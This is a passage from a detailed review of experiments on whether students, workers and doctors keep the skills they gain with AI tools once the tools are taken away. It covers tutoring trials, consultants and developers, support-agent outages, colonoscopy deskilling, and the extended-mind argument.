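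This is the longest delay in any of the randomized comparisons with students who had no AI, but the trial has several weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Barcaui didn't check whether the control group really avoided AI. Each student prepared one topic, while the test covered the whole set, so it's unclear how much of a student's score came from their own preparation. He also gave no test at the end of the two weeks, so the data can't show whether the ChatGPT users forgot faster or had learned less to begin with. In his graph of forgetting, he simply assumes that both groups started at 100%.

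The ChatGPT users also said they had spent 3.2 hours on the task, and the others 5.8 hours. Barcaui adjusted for this and still found a difference of 6.5 percentage points, so he concludes that shorter study time doesn't explain all of the harm from ChatGPT. But the adjustment compares students who studied for about 4.5 hours, and few in either group studied for close to that long. The reported test statistic for the difference in hours, 4.9, is also less than half of what the averages and spreads in the paper imply. The unadjusted difference of 11 points is easier to defend as the effect of allowing ChatGPT, which includes the effect of studying for less time.

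Larger studies without random assignment find a similar pattern over longer periods. The Decoder's *A 26,000-student study shows AI's hidden learning cost takes two full years* describes research that compared students before and after they started using AI with students who hadn't started yet. Six months after first use, homework scores had risen by 18% and scores on monthly closed-book exams had fallen by 20%. Entrance exam scores fell by 18 to 24%, but the full drop took about two years to appear. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026) analysed 3.2 million learning interactions recorded over ten years in the mathematics practice program ALEKS. They concluded that generative AI had reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built.

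Students who take up AI may differ from those who don't in ways that also affect their exam results. For example, a student who is losing interest in school might start using AI for homework, and would have done worse even without it. Over ten years, schools and students also change for many reasons besides AI. These studies make it more plausible that losses can last in ordinary schooling, but they are poor evidence of how large the losses are.

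### Students who learned more with AI

In 2025 Greg Kestin and colleagues published a trial with 194 students in an undergraduate physics course. They compared an AI tutor with an *active learning* class, in which students work through problems and discuss them instead of mostly listening. *AI-supported virtual laboratory for flipped physics learning* reports that students in the trial learned more in less time with the tutor, and were more engaged and motivated. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class.

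This result is impressive because the comparison group had active learning, which usually works better than lectures. The Turkish trial tested what AI adds for students practising by themselves with a book, while Kestin and colleagues tested whether a carefully designed tutor could do better than a good class. They measured what students had learned from particular lessons, so the trial doesn't show how much of the advantage remained by the end of the course.

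The best evidence for a lasting gain comes from a trial by Zara Contractor and Germán Reyes, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*. It is the source of the gain of 0.27 standard deviations that *When AI performs, what remains?* cites. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College in the United States 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Some students could use ChatGPT or any other generative AI, and 68% of them did. The others could use the web and the library but no AI.

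Everyone then answered five questions without help. Students in the AI group scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. About a week later, they scored 5.1 points higher on ten new questions, on which the control group averaged 49.5%. The two differences are the same size in standard deviations (0.27) because scores on the longer test were less spread out. Students had no reason to prepare for the second test, and only about 5% had looked anything up between the tests.

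Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to found little difference between essays written with and without AI. A week later, however, when all the students wrote another essay on the same topic without help, those who had earlier had AI wrote more clearly (by 0.30 standard deviations) and kept closer to the question (by 0.26). Their accuracy, use of evidence and organization also improved, but not significantly, and their overall rating did not improve significantly either. The two significant results are suggestive, especially since the knowledge tests point the same way, but they are only two of several ratings and would be more convincing if another trial found them too.

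Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating could explain up to a third of the immediate gain, because students in the AI group were more likely to break the rules during the first test. That would still leave a gain of about 4.5 points.

AI can also help without a conversation. In *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, 274 people worked on mathematics problems with hints written by ChatGPT, hints written by human tutors, or no hints. Scores rose by 17% with ChatGPT's hints and by 1.85% without hints. ChatGPT's hints produced a larger gain than the human tutors' hints, but the difference could be due to chance.

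Contractor and Reyes compared their results with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments, and found an average effect of 0.18 standard deviations in favor of AI. The average doesn't seem to include Barcaui's trial, since they mention only two other experiments that tested retention. Each of those found a gain of 0.41, one in writing cover letters after 24 hours and the other in changing computer code after a week. The systems differ too much for the average to be a good guide to the effect of any one of them. The individual results are more useful, and they tend to be positive where AI coached students and negative where it could do the exercises for them.

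### Tutors in ordinary classrooms

Trials that brought AI tutors into ordinary schools and courses have also had mixed results. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (June 2026) reports that eight weeks of teacher-led lessons with its Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than students there typically gain in a year. In *One Click Away* (August 2026), Oreopoulos and Low found small gains in 18 Tennessee middle schools that used the practice website Khan Academy with an AI tutor, similar to those from the website without the tutor. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (October 2026) compared sections of the same courses at an American university and found that access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations.

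These numbers don't all measure what students can do alone. A final grade often combines exams with homework, which students can do with AI, including those with ChatGPT but no official tutor, so the fall of 0.37 isn't a reliable estimate of a lasting loss. The gain of 0.26 in Sierra Leone is lasting if the students took the final test without the tutor, but the figure alone doesn't show whether they did. Teachers also led those sessions, so some of the benefit may come from how they taught with the tutor.

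The Tennessee students seldom used the AI, so their scores are weak evidence of what practice with it does. Low use is common. *Access is Not Enough* (2026) describes two trials in which elementary schools set aside time for an AI reading program. Among children without a human helper, nearly half never used the program, and the rest averaged two to five minutes a week. A trial with so little use can show that giving children an AI program achieves little, but not whether they would learn from using it.

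### Immediate and delayed tests

The next table lists the experiments in which learners worked without AI at the end. Effects are in standard deviations unless otherwise noted, and a minus sign means people who had the AI, or more of it, did worse.

| Experiment | Comparison | When people worked without AI | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Base | Books and notes | Same session | −0.19 |
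| Bastani and colleagues, GPT Tutor | Books and notes | Same session | −0.01 |
| Liu and colleagues, repeated fraction experiment | No AI | Immediately | −0.20 |
| Liu and colleagues, reading | No AI | Immediately | −0.42 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Web and library | Same session | 0.27 |
| Contractor and Reyes | Web and library | One week later | 0.27 |
| Chess training | AI alerts without the button | After 12 weeks, and again weeks later | Improved 30% instead of 64% |
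| Barcaui | Books, notes and web search | 45 days later | −0.68 |

Both immediate and delayed tests show gains and losses, so the length of the delay doesn't explain why some results are positive and others negative. Only Contractor and Reyes tested students both immediately and later and included a group without AI, so only their trial shows how an effect changed over time. The estimated advantage, measured in points, fell by about a quarter over a week, but the estimates are too imprecise to confirm a real decline.

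### Copying answers

A student who copies a solution skips the work that might have taught them something. In the Turkish trial, the message students most often sent to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", which fits this explanation.

But GPT Base answered correctly only 51% of the time, so its mistakes might have misled students instead. Bastani and colleagues checked this by comparing students' results on matching practice and exam problems. When GPT Base tended to reason wrongly about a practice problem, students did much worse on that problem but no worse than expected on the matching exam problem. Students seem to have learned about as little from sound solutions as from faulty ones, which makes sense if they copied both without studying them. The evidence on arithmetic mistakes is less clear, because these may have lowered exam scores slightly.

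Liu and colleagues asked people in their repeated fraction experiment how they had used the AI:

| | Share of the AI group | Test problems solved | Change from the easy problems at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or explanations | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| Control group | | 77% | +1 point |

People who asked the AI for answers scored 12 points lower than the control group, and people who asked for hints scored almost as well as the control group, but these results may not come from how they used the AI. People who ignored the AI scored 12 points higher than the control group, although neither group had used AI, so they must have been better at fractions or more willing to work. People who asked for answers may have been worse at fractions or less willing to work. The groups did about equally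 well on the three easy problems at the start, but such a short test could miss real differences in ability.

Random assignment allows a fairer estimate. The control group should contain about the same share of people who would have ignored the AI, and they presumably scored about 89% too. The rest of the control group would then average about 75%, compared with 68% for the people who used the AI at all. Using it therefore lowered scores by about 7 points on average, though this estimate doesn't separate the effect of getting answers from that of getting hints.

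The same problem affects Contractor and Reyes' comparison of students who used AI to explain concepts with students who had it do the writing. On the knowledge test a week later, the first group scored 0.29 standard deviations above the control group and the second scored 0.19 above. Their overall essay ratings were 0.22 and 0.02 above the control group's, respectively. None of these four differences is statistically significant, and each group had only a few dozen students. Students who used AI for explanations plausibly did gain, but the trial doesn't establish that they gained more than the others.

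Other research that groups students by what they chose to do has the same weakness. Contractor and Reyes describe work by Strömberg and colleagues in which exam losses were greatest among students who finished homework unusually fast and scored unusually high on it. AIhub's *How does AI affect how we learn?* (2025) describes students who revised essays with ChatGPT, often by pasting in its sentences. These students produced higher-scoring essays but gained no more knowledge than those who revised without ChatGPT.

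The better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers decided who could get solutions. Students using GPT Base, which gave solutions, scored 5 points lower on the exam than students using GPT Tutor, which withheld them. GPT Tutor also had more accurate information, but the analysis of GPT Base's mistakes makes that a less likely reason for the difference. In the chess experiment, the button was the only difference between the groups. Together these results are good evidence that easy access to solutions reduces learning. They don't show that hints produce more learning than practice without AI, since students who used GPT Tutor only matched the control group.

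### Less practice at remembering

Barcaui offers a related explanation. Recalling something usually strengthens the memory more than rereading it does. He cites a review that found consistent benefits from this *retrieval practice* across 50 experiments in schools and classrooms. A student who asks ChatGPT for an explanation doesn't have to recall anything, and so may remember the material less well 45 days later.

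Barcaui didn't record how his students studied, so his trial can't test this explanation. Contractor and Reyes recorded how students divided their time, and those with AI spent a smaller share of it writing and a larger share reading and searching. If producing text from memory were the main source of learning, they should have remembered less, but they remembered more. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because writing an essay with the sources open isn't the same as recalling facts without them.

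Retrieval also fits some skills better than others. Someone who adds fractions has to carry out a procedure, and a chess player has to search for a move in a position they may never have seen. The chess players missed practice at searching when they pressed the button. Their losses came from asking for help in positions that were difficult but within their ability. Help with very easy or very hard positions made little difference, probably because the players had little to learn from working on those alone. But players chose when to press the button, so the pattern across difficulty levels is less certain than the overall loss.

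### Giving up sooner

Liu and colleagues argue that AI makes people less persistent. Once someone is used to getting an answer in seconds, a problem that takes two minutes may feel unreasonably hard. They counted skipped problems as unsolved, so we can roughly estimate from their figures how much lower persistence could explain.

In the first fraction experiment, the AI group solved 17 percentage points fewer test problems than the control group, with 9 points more skipped and 8 points more answered wrong. The gap was 6 points in the repeated experiment (3 skipped, 3 wrong) and 13 points in the reading experiment (7 skipped, 6 wrong). Extra skipping accounts for at most about half of each gap, since people would have got some of the skipped problems wrong anyway. The division isn't exact, because people can also give up by typing a careless answer instead of skipping.

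Nothing depended on the score in these experiments, so people lost nothing by skipping. But the Turkish exam counted toward students' grades, and GPT Base still lowered scores, which suggests that low motivation on an unimportant test isn't the whole explanation.

Persistence also matters during practice. The chess players with the button completed 24% fewer training games, and many said that using it made them feel they had achieved less. If improvement were proportional to the number of games, the drop in games would have reduced the gain from 64% to about 49%. The gain was 30%, so the players probably also learned less from each game.

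### The shock of losing the AI

When students do worse on a test after the AI is taken away, part of the loss may come from discouragement at losing the AI rather than from poorer learning. That part might disappear after a few more problems.

Liu and colleagues' experiments are the most open to this objection. They told the AI group that ChatGPT wouldn't be available for some problems, but the test began without warning and had only three problems, too few to show whether people would have recovered. The sidebar they gave the control group in the repeated experiment removes only part of the difficulty, because losing a panel of familiar examples is a much smaller disappointment than losing a system that answers everything.

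The study in Turkey repeated the same routine of practice and exam four times, so from the second session on, students should have known that the AI would be taken away. Chess players still showed a loss weeks after training, and Barcaui's students took their test 45 days after the task, long after any surprise would have worn off. Sudden removal could therefore explain some or all of the small loss in the fraction experiment, but it explains the delayed losses poorly. Contractor and Reyes' students showed a gain even though they took their first test without AI right after a learning period with it.

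### Shorter study

How long students work may matter as much as how they use the AI. Contractor and Reyes gave students 35 minutes, and both groups spent about 33 of them on the task. Students had little else to do in the laboratory, so any time AI saved on writing went into reading. Barcaui's students could stop once they had prepared a talk, and those with ChatGPT worked a little over half as many hours as those without it. The Decoder describes research in which the average time on a homework assignment fell from 64 minutes to 45 after students took up AI.

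AI may help students learn more per minute but still leave them knowing less if they stop studying sooner. Contractor and Reyes make this point about their own result, and they don't conclude that wider use of AI will raise learning overall. A teacher who wanted the same gain would probably have to ask students to work for a fixed time rather than until they finish an essay.

Students in Turkey practised in sessions of the same fixed length whether they had GPT Base or a textbook, so shorter study can't explain the loss there. But students with GPT Base could spend that time copying.

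## Do workers keep the gains they make with AI on the job?

Copying an AI's answer defeats the purpose of a student's exercise, but at work it may produce just what the employer wanted. Whether the employee also becomes more able depends on where they started. People who use AI for an unfamiliar job may or may not learn to do it, and people who improve at their usual job with AI may or may not stay better without it. Experts who come to rely on AI may lose a skill they already had. Researchers have mostly studied these three possibilities in different occupations and with different methods.

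### Consultants doing data scientists' work

In spring 2024, consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) attempted tasks that the firm would normally give to data scientists. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues report in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers* that they randomly gave half the consultants ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and about 20 minutes of training in using it. The others worked without ChatGPT but received training in using web resources such as Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers.

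Each consultant did two of three tasks and had up to 90 minutes for each. The tasks were to clean up data with Python code, answer questions about statistics, and build a model for predicting football results. BCG and OpenAI designed them so that anyone who simply handed them to ChatGPT would get a wrong answer. The table shows how many percentage points each of the two groups scored below the average of BCG data scientists who worked without AI.

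| Task | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | −63 | −14 | 49 |
| Statistics | −32 | −12 | 20 |
| Prediction | −43 | −26 | 17 |

Afterwards everyone answered five technical questions, with instructions not to use ChatGPT. The group that had worked with ChatGPT did no better than the control group. According to an earlier version of the paper, *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, the differences on individual questions ranged from 7.5 percentage points in favor of the control group to 4.9 points in favor of the ChatGPT group. None was significant at the 5% level, and their average was almost zero.

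Of the 986 consultants assigned to a group, only 573 began and 487 finished both tasks. Among those who began, 87% of the ChatGPT group finished, compared with 83% of the control group. To check whether this difference in dropout could have produced the gains, Wiles and colleagues calculated upper and lower limits for the gains, assuming that the extra people who stayed in the ChatGPT group were either its best or its worst performers. The gain in coding stayed between 47 and 56 points, and the gains on the other tasks also remained.

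Those limits apply to the tasks. The quiz is missing far more answers, with only 253 to 418 people answering each of four of its five questions. If unsure people skipped questions more often in one group than in the other, the quiz results could hide a real difference between the groups.

A rough calculation from the published figures puts the average difference on the quiz at zero, give or take about 0.2 standard deviations. The quiz would probably have detected a gain like the 0.27 that undergraduates kept after writing an essay with AI, but it could easily have missed a gain of 0.1. Detecting either gain also depends on whether the questions covered what the consultants might have learned. The statistics question asked for the probability that a coin lands heads three times in a row, and 91% of the control group got it right, which left little room for improvement. Only one question was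 about writing code, the task where ChatGPT had helped most.

The scores may be equal because both groups learned about the same amount. The control group had also spent up to three hours on unfamiliar problems, with the web to help. Nobody took the quiz beforehand, so the scores can't show how much either group learned. The earlier version's statement that "little to no knowledge is retained" therefore claims more than the data support. The newer version correctly says only that there is no evidence of more lasting knowledge in the ChatGPT group.

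The consultants didn't clearly become better judges of the tool either. After the tasks, the ChatGPT group put GPT-4's chance of solving four problems it couldn't solve 5 to 10 percentage points higher than the control group did. The consultants also had little reason to study how their answers worked. BCG promised recognition to people whose answers were in the top half, according to the instructions in *Online Appendix for Generative AI as a Temporary Exoskeleton*.

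### Developers learning a programming library

For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) built a quiz that matched the practice much more closely. They recruited 52 software developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. The developers had up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio. Half of them had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone could search the web and read instructions (Lenharo, 2026, *Is AI ruining our skills?*).

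All 52 then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the seven concepts the tasks had introduced. The AI group averaged 50% and the control group 67%, an effect of −0.74 standard deviations. With so few people, the interval runs from about −1.3 to −0.2, so the true loss could be anywhere from small to very large. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. The control group had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably helped them learn.

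The AI group reported learning less than the control group did. They judged AI's effect on themselves more accurately than the METR developers who wrongly thought it had made them faster.

Shen and Tamkin found no significant time saving with AI, partly because some people spent a lot of time talking to the assistant, including one who spent a total of 11 minutes writing questions. The 35-minute limit also makes AI look less useful than it was. Everyone with AI finished the second task in time, but four people in the control group didn't, and their recorded times leave out the extra time they would have needed. In an earlier pilot with 20 people, AI did save time. The control group in that pilot had struggled with ordinary Python syntax, so the researchers gave everyone syntax hints in the main study.

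Keeping people away from AI was also hard in the pilots. On the first recruitment website Shen and Tamkin tried, 35% of the group that wasn't supposed to use AI did so anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to another website where they could record participants' screens. The BCG consultants were told not to use ChatGPT on their quiz, but if many in both groups did, their scores would understate the difference in knowledge between the groups.

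From the recordings, Shen and Tamkin sorted most of the AI group into six patterns of use:

| How people used the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
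| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned who had the assistant, but people chose how to use it, so the table can't show that asking about concepts protects learning. The groups are also tiny, and the one with the best score has only two people. Liu and colleagues' fraction experiment also can't show that this way of using the assistant protects learning, because people chose it themselves.

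The twelve people in the last three rows averaged 69%, close to the control group's 67%, while the twelve in the first three rows averaged 33%. AI may still have lowered scores in both sets, because the control group must also have contained stronger and weaker developers. Suppose its stronger half averaged 80% and its weaker half 54%. If the people who asked about concepts or explanations resembled the stronger half, and the others resembled the weaker half, AI would have lowered the first group's scores by 11 points and the second group's by 21. To find out whether it did, researchers would have to assign the ways of using the assistant at random, as the Turkish school experiment did with its two versions of GPT-4.

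The results of the two workplace experiments are compatible. A loss of 0.74 standard deviations would have shown up among the consultants, but a loss of about 0.2 is just within the margin of error of both results. The developers' quiz was also more likely to detect a difference, because it tested exactly what they had just practised. Neither experiment tested people again later, and in both they did unfamiliar work for a few hours at most, so the results are weak evidence of what happens over months in a job.

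### What outages reveal about customer-support agents

Employers can't easily take a useful tool away from their staff for an experiment, but tools sometimes break down. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025), in *Generative AI at Work*, used such breakdowns to study 5,172 customer-support agents at a large business software company. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 followed the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more.

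Technical faults occasionally cut off the assistant's suggestions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during these outages, agents were still more productive than before they had the assistant. The improvement was larger among agents who had used it longer and followed its suggestions more closely.

An outage works as a *natural experiment*, an event outside the researchers' control that changes who gets a treatment for reasons unrelated to the outcome. It serves as an unannounced withdrawal test in the middle of ordinary work, with real customers. Agents also get better through experience, however, so the calculation needs other agents for comparison. The company introduced the assistant gradually, and those who were still waiting for it can show how much people improve without it. The figures below are invented and show problems resolved per hour:

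| | At the start | Some months later | Some months later, during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents who got the assistant | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.2 |
| Agents still waiting for it | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The agents with the assistant improved by 0.3. Experience accounts for 0.1 of this, since the other group improved by that much without the assistant. Another 0.1 disappeared when the outage removed the suggestions, so it is an assistance gap. The remaining 0.1 is the lasting gain: (2.2 − 2.0) − (2.1 − 2.0).

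This reasoning assumes that the chats agents handle during an outage are about as difficult as the others. If the system tends to fail when many customers write in at once, perhaps all with the same simple question, agents will look more able than they are. It also assumes that agents can't put off difficult chats until the suggestions come back, which is less of a worry when outages are unexpected and customers are waiting. Finally, it assumes that agents make a normal effort during the outage. If they know the assistant will soon return, they may work harder for an hour than they could for a month, or they may not try as hard as usual.

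Even if all of this holds, an outage shows only what agents can do soon after they last saw a suggestion, not what they would remember half a year after losing the assistant. Agents who followed the suggestions closely gained more, but they chose how closely to follow them, so this comparison has the same weakness as the developers' six patterns.

Still, this is the best evidence that workers can keep part of what they gain with AI. A plausible reason the support agents did, when the consultants apparently didn't, is that customers ask about the same products again and again, whereas the consultants met each kind of problem only once. An agent who sees a good suggested reply and has to decide whether to send it gets a worked example they can reuse the same week.

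### Experienced doctors on days without AI

Experts, who may have built their skill over decades, have more to lose than new employees. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and removes *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. The *adenoma detection rate* is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention, so clinics use the rate to judge how well their doctors perform.

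Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged nearly 28 years of experience. In late 2021 the clinics introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The system was on or off depending on the date, so the same doctors worked both with and without it. The researchers compared the three months before the system arrived with the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after its arrival.

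| | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth. If AI caused the decline, a few months of using it weakened a skill the doctors had built over decades.

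But Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison group of doctors who never got the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could also explain the fall. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme, and the clinics used the free capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients examined without AI were now slightly younger, and more of them were men. Adjusting for age and sex didn't remove the fall, but it only separated patients under 60 from older ones, and more than a third of the examinations had no recorded reason. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks differences between the patients probably remain.

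If the patients who came after New Year had fewer adenomas, the detection rate should have fallen whether the AI was on or off. It was lower in both cases, though the fall with AI on could be due to chance. This makes a change in patients a serious rival explanation, but doctors who had become less attentive in general would also produce this pattern.

The same figures help answer another of Zhou's objections, that it isn't clear whether all the later patients were randomly assigned to days with or without AI. If staff had steered patients with more worrying symptoms toward the AI days, the rate would have dropped on the other days but not overall. Across all 1,382 later examinations, the rate was 24.0%, still well below 28.4%.

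Zhou also points out that Budzyń and colleagues had no record of how long doctors spent looking while they withdrew the camera. Doctors who hurry find fewer adenomas, and a long waiting list might make them hurry. The fall also varied widely between doctors. Among the five women it was 15.1 percentage points, and among the 14 men it was 2.9, which could be chance. Because the result depends so much on a few doctors, it is less certain than an interval based on 1,443 examinations suggests.

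It isn't clear what the doctors would have lost, either. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved around the screen less when an AI was also looking for growths. The detection rate would fall if doctors got out of the habit of searching every fold of the bowel, which they could probably get back quickly, but also if they no longer recognized flat adenomas, which might require retraining. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per examination hardly changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), so the drop in detection seems to have been mainly in less serious growths.

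### The search for the same loss elsewhere

A Norwegian trial published in June 2026 did not find the loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was gone. The outcome was the share of examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp, or growth, of 5 millimetres or more. Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.

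| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After the AI was removed, their rate stayed above the starting level, but the patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease. Once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for such differences, the advantage disappeared. The experienced doctors' rate didn't change significantly in any phase.

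For the experienced doctors in Norway, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before it (interval 0.76 to 1.12). In Poland, the ratio was 0.69 (interval 0.53 to 0.89). The Norwegian result is therefore evidence against a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but both results are compatible with a 15 or 20% drop in the odds.

Another difference between the studies is that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when Budzyń and colleagues measured their work without it, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the harm may fade once doctors stop using AI. Two other differences could matter as much. The Norwegian trial did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, and the Polish doctors may have been missing mostly small growths. AI had also never improved the experienced Norwegian doctors' results, so they may not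 have relied on it enough to lose any skill.

The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group of doctors without AI. For the less experienced doctors, an average of 17 months passed between the first and last phases, and doctors at that stage normally improve over time. A loss from AI could have cancelled out that improvement. Three of the seven doctors did only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues see the same problem with the passage of time in a three-year study by Okumura and others, in which doctors' detection rates without AI held steady after AI was introduced.

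The evidence on trainees is thinner still. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reviewed the past records of six doctors and found that those who had trained with AI later did better colonoscopies by several measures. With so few doctors, differences in talent or teaching could easily explain the result.

Recent reviews show how little evidence there is. *Augmentation or erosion?*, which covers AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* compares the Polish and Norwegian results and calls the research inconsistent.

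All of these studies cover at most a few years, and a skill may take longer to disappear. Lenharo describes work by Tapani Rinta-Kahila on accountants who had used non-AI automated software for more than a decade. When they lost the software, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This is a much clearer loss than the one in Poland, and it followed a longer period of disuse than anyone has yet been able to observe with modern AI.

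### Why productivity figures can't answer these questions

Companies usually measure how much their staff produce with AI, since that is what they pay for, but this doesn't show whether workers keep the gains. The consultants did much better work with AI but then showed no advantage on the quiz, while the support agents apparently kept part of their gain.

Productivity figures can even look like evidence of learning when they aren't. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that support agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The assistant may have taught the newer agents four months' worth of skill, or it may only have raised their output while they used it. Suppose agents without AI resolve 2.2 problems an hour after two months and 2.6 after six, and the suggestions add 0.4 to anyone's rate. The newer agents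 would then reach 2.6 with AI without having learned anything extra, and would drop back to 2.2 in the first outage. Only the outages made it possible to tell these two explanations apart.

Comparing results with and without AI can hide a loss of existing skill. In the Polish clinics after AI arrived, the detection rate was about 3 percentage points higher with AI than without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but a manager who saw only those months might conclude that AI was helping. Even with AI, though, doctors were finding adenomas in fewer patients than in the months before it arrived. If AI had weakened their skill, the higher rate with AI would make up for only part of the loss it had caused.

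Budzyń and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill among doctors used to AI may have inflated its benefit in earlier randomized trials. In the 44 trials that Zhou cites, doctors found adenomas in 44.7% of patients with AI and 36.7% without. Zhou replies that the suggestion is hard to support without checking, for each trial, whether the doctors working without AI had already been using it. Where they had, randomly assigning patients wouldn't have solved the problem, because the same doctors would have treated both groups, and any loss of skill would have affected their work without AI. The crossover trials that Budzyń and colleagues recommend could have the same problem, since a short break between phases can't undo a habit. A trial measuring lost skill would have to give AI to some doctors and not to others.

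## If the AI is always available, does it matter whose ability it is?

The customer-support agents lost the AI's suggestions only during occasional faults, so their employer might reasonably ask why it matters how well the agents work without them. Few companies test their accountants without a spreadsheet. If people will nearly always have the AI, the ability it lends them may be all they need.

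### The case that borrowed competence is real

The best-known philosophical argument for this attitude comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which Clark and Chalmers hold that things outside the head can be part of a person's mind. One of their examples is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in their imagination, which takes about 1,000 milliseconds, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 300. Players often press the button just to find out whether the shape will fit. If a brain implant rotated the shape, we would call this part of the player's thinking, and Clark and Chalmers see no reason to treat the button differently because it is outside the skull.

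Clark and Chalmers's more famous example is about memory. Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the museum's address and goes there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, because the notebook does for him what memory does for her.

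On this view, competence can be a person's own even if they score poorly on a withdrawal test. Clark and Chalmers accept that people do worse when they lose a tool, but point out that people would also do worse if they lost part of their brain. In the invented example from the first section, people who practised with AI scored 82 with it and 54 without it. A follower of Clark and Chalmers could say that 82 is their real ability and 54 is how well they do after the equivalent of an injury.

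### Does an AI service meet the conditions?

Clark and Chalmers don't think a person's mind includes everything the person can look up. They name four features that make Otto's notebook clearly part of his mind, though they consider the last one debatable.

| Condition | Otto's notebook | An AI service |
|---|---|---|
| The person rarely acts without consulting it | Yes | True of some heavy users |
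| The information is easy to get | Yes, he carries it everywhere | Usually, but not in an outage, a closed-book exam or a workplace that bans it |
| The person accepts the information automatically | Yes | Many users do, though it may be wrong |
| The person consciously accepted it in the past | Yes, he wrote it down | Not if the answer is new |

"The Extended Mind" (1998) said the internet would probably fail several of its conditions for counting as part of a person's mind, unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, good at using them and trusting. Many people who use AI every day now fit that description.

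Automatic trust is the most awkward condition for treating an AI's answers as one's own. In the film-trivia experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, people whose AI was nearly always wrong almost stopped saying that they didn't know. They met this condition very well, while someone who checks each answer before using it doesn't. The more sensibly people use an AI that makes mistakes, the weaker the case for calling its answers their own beliefs.

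The company that runs an AI service can also change it, raise its price or close it without its users doing anything. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe something that another person had slipped into his notebook, and they leave the question open. Replacing the model behind a chatbot raises a similar question for millions of users at once. Clark and Chalmers aren't worried by occasional interruptions, since Inga also loses access to her memory when she sleeps. But an outage affects everyone who uses the service, so colleagues who rely on it can't cover for each other as they could if one of them were tired.

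These difficulties mostly concern beliefs. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates the claim about Otto's beliefs from a less contentious claim about processing, for example that a calculator someone always carries may be part of how they think. An assistant that writes routine code is more like the calculator, so it mainly has to be available and working when the person needs it.

### Is a tool that someone depends on part of their mind?

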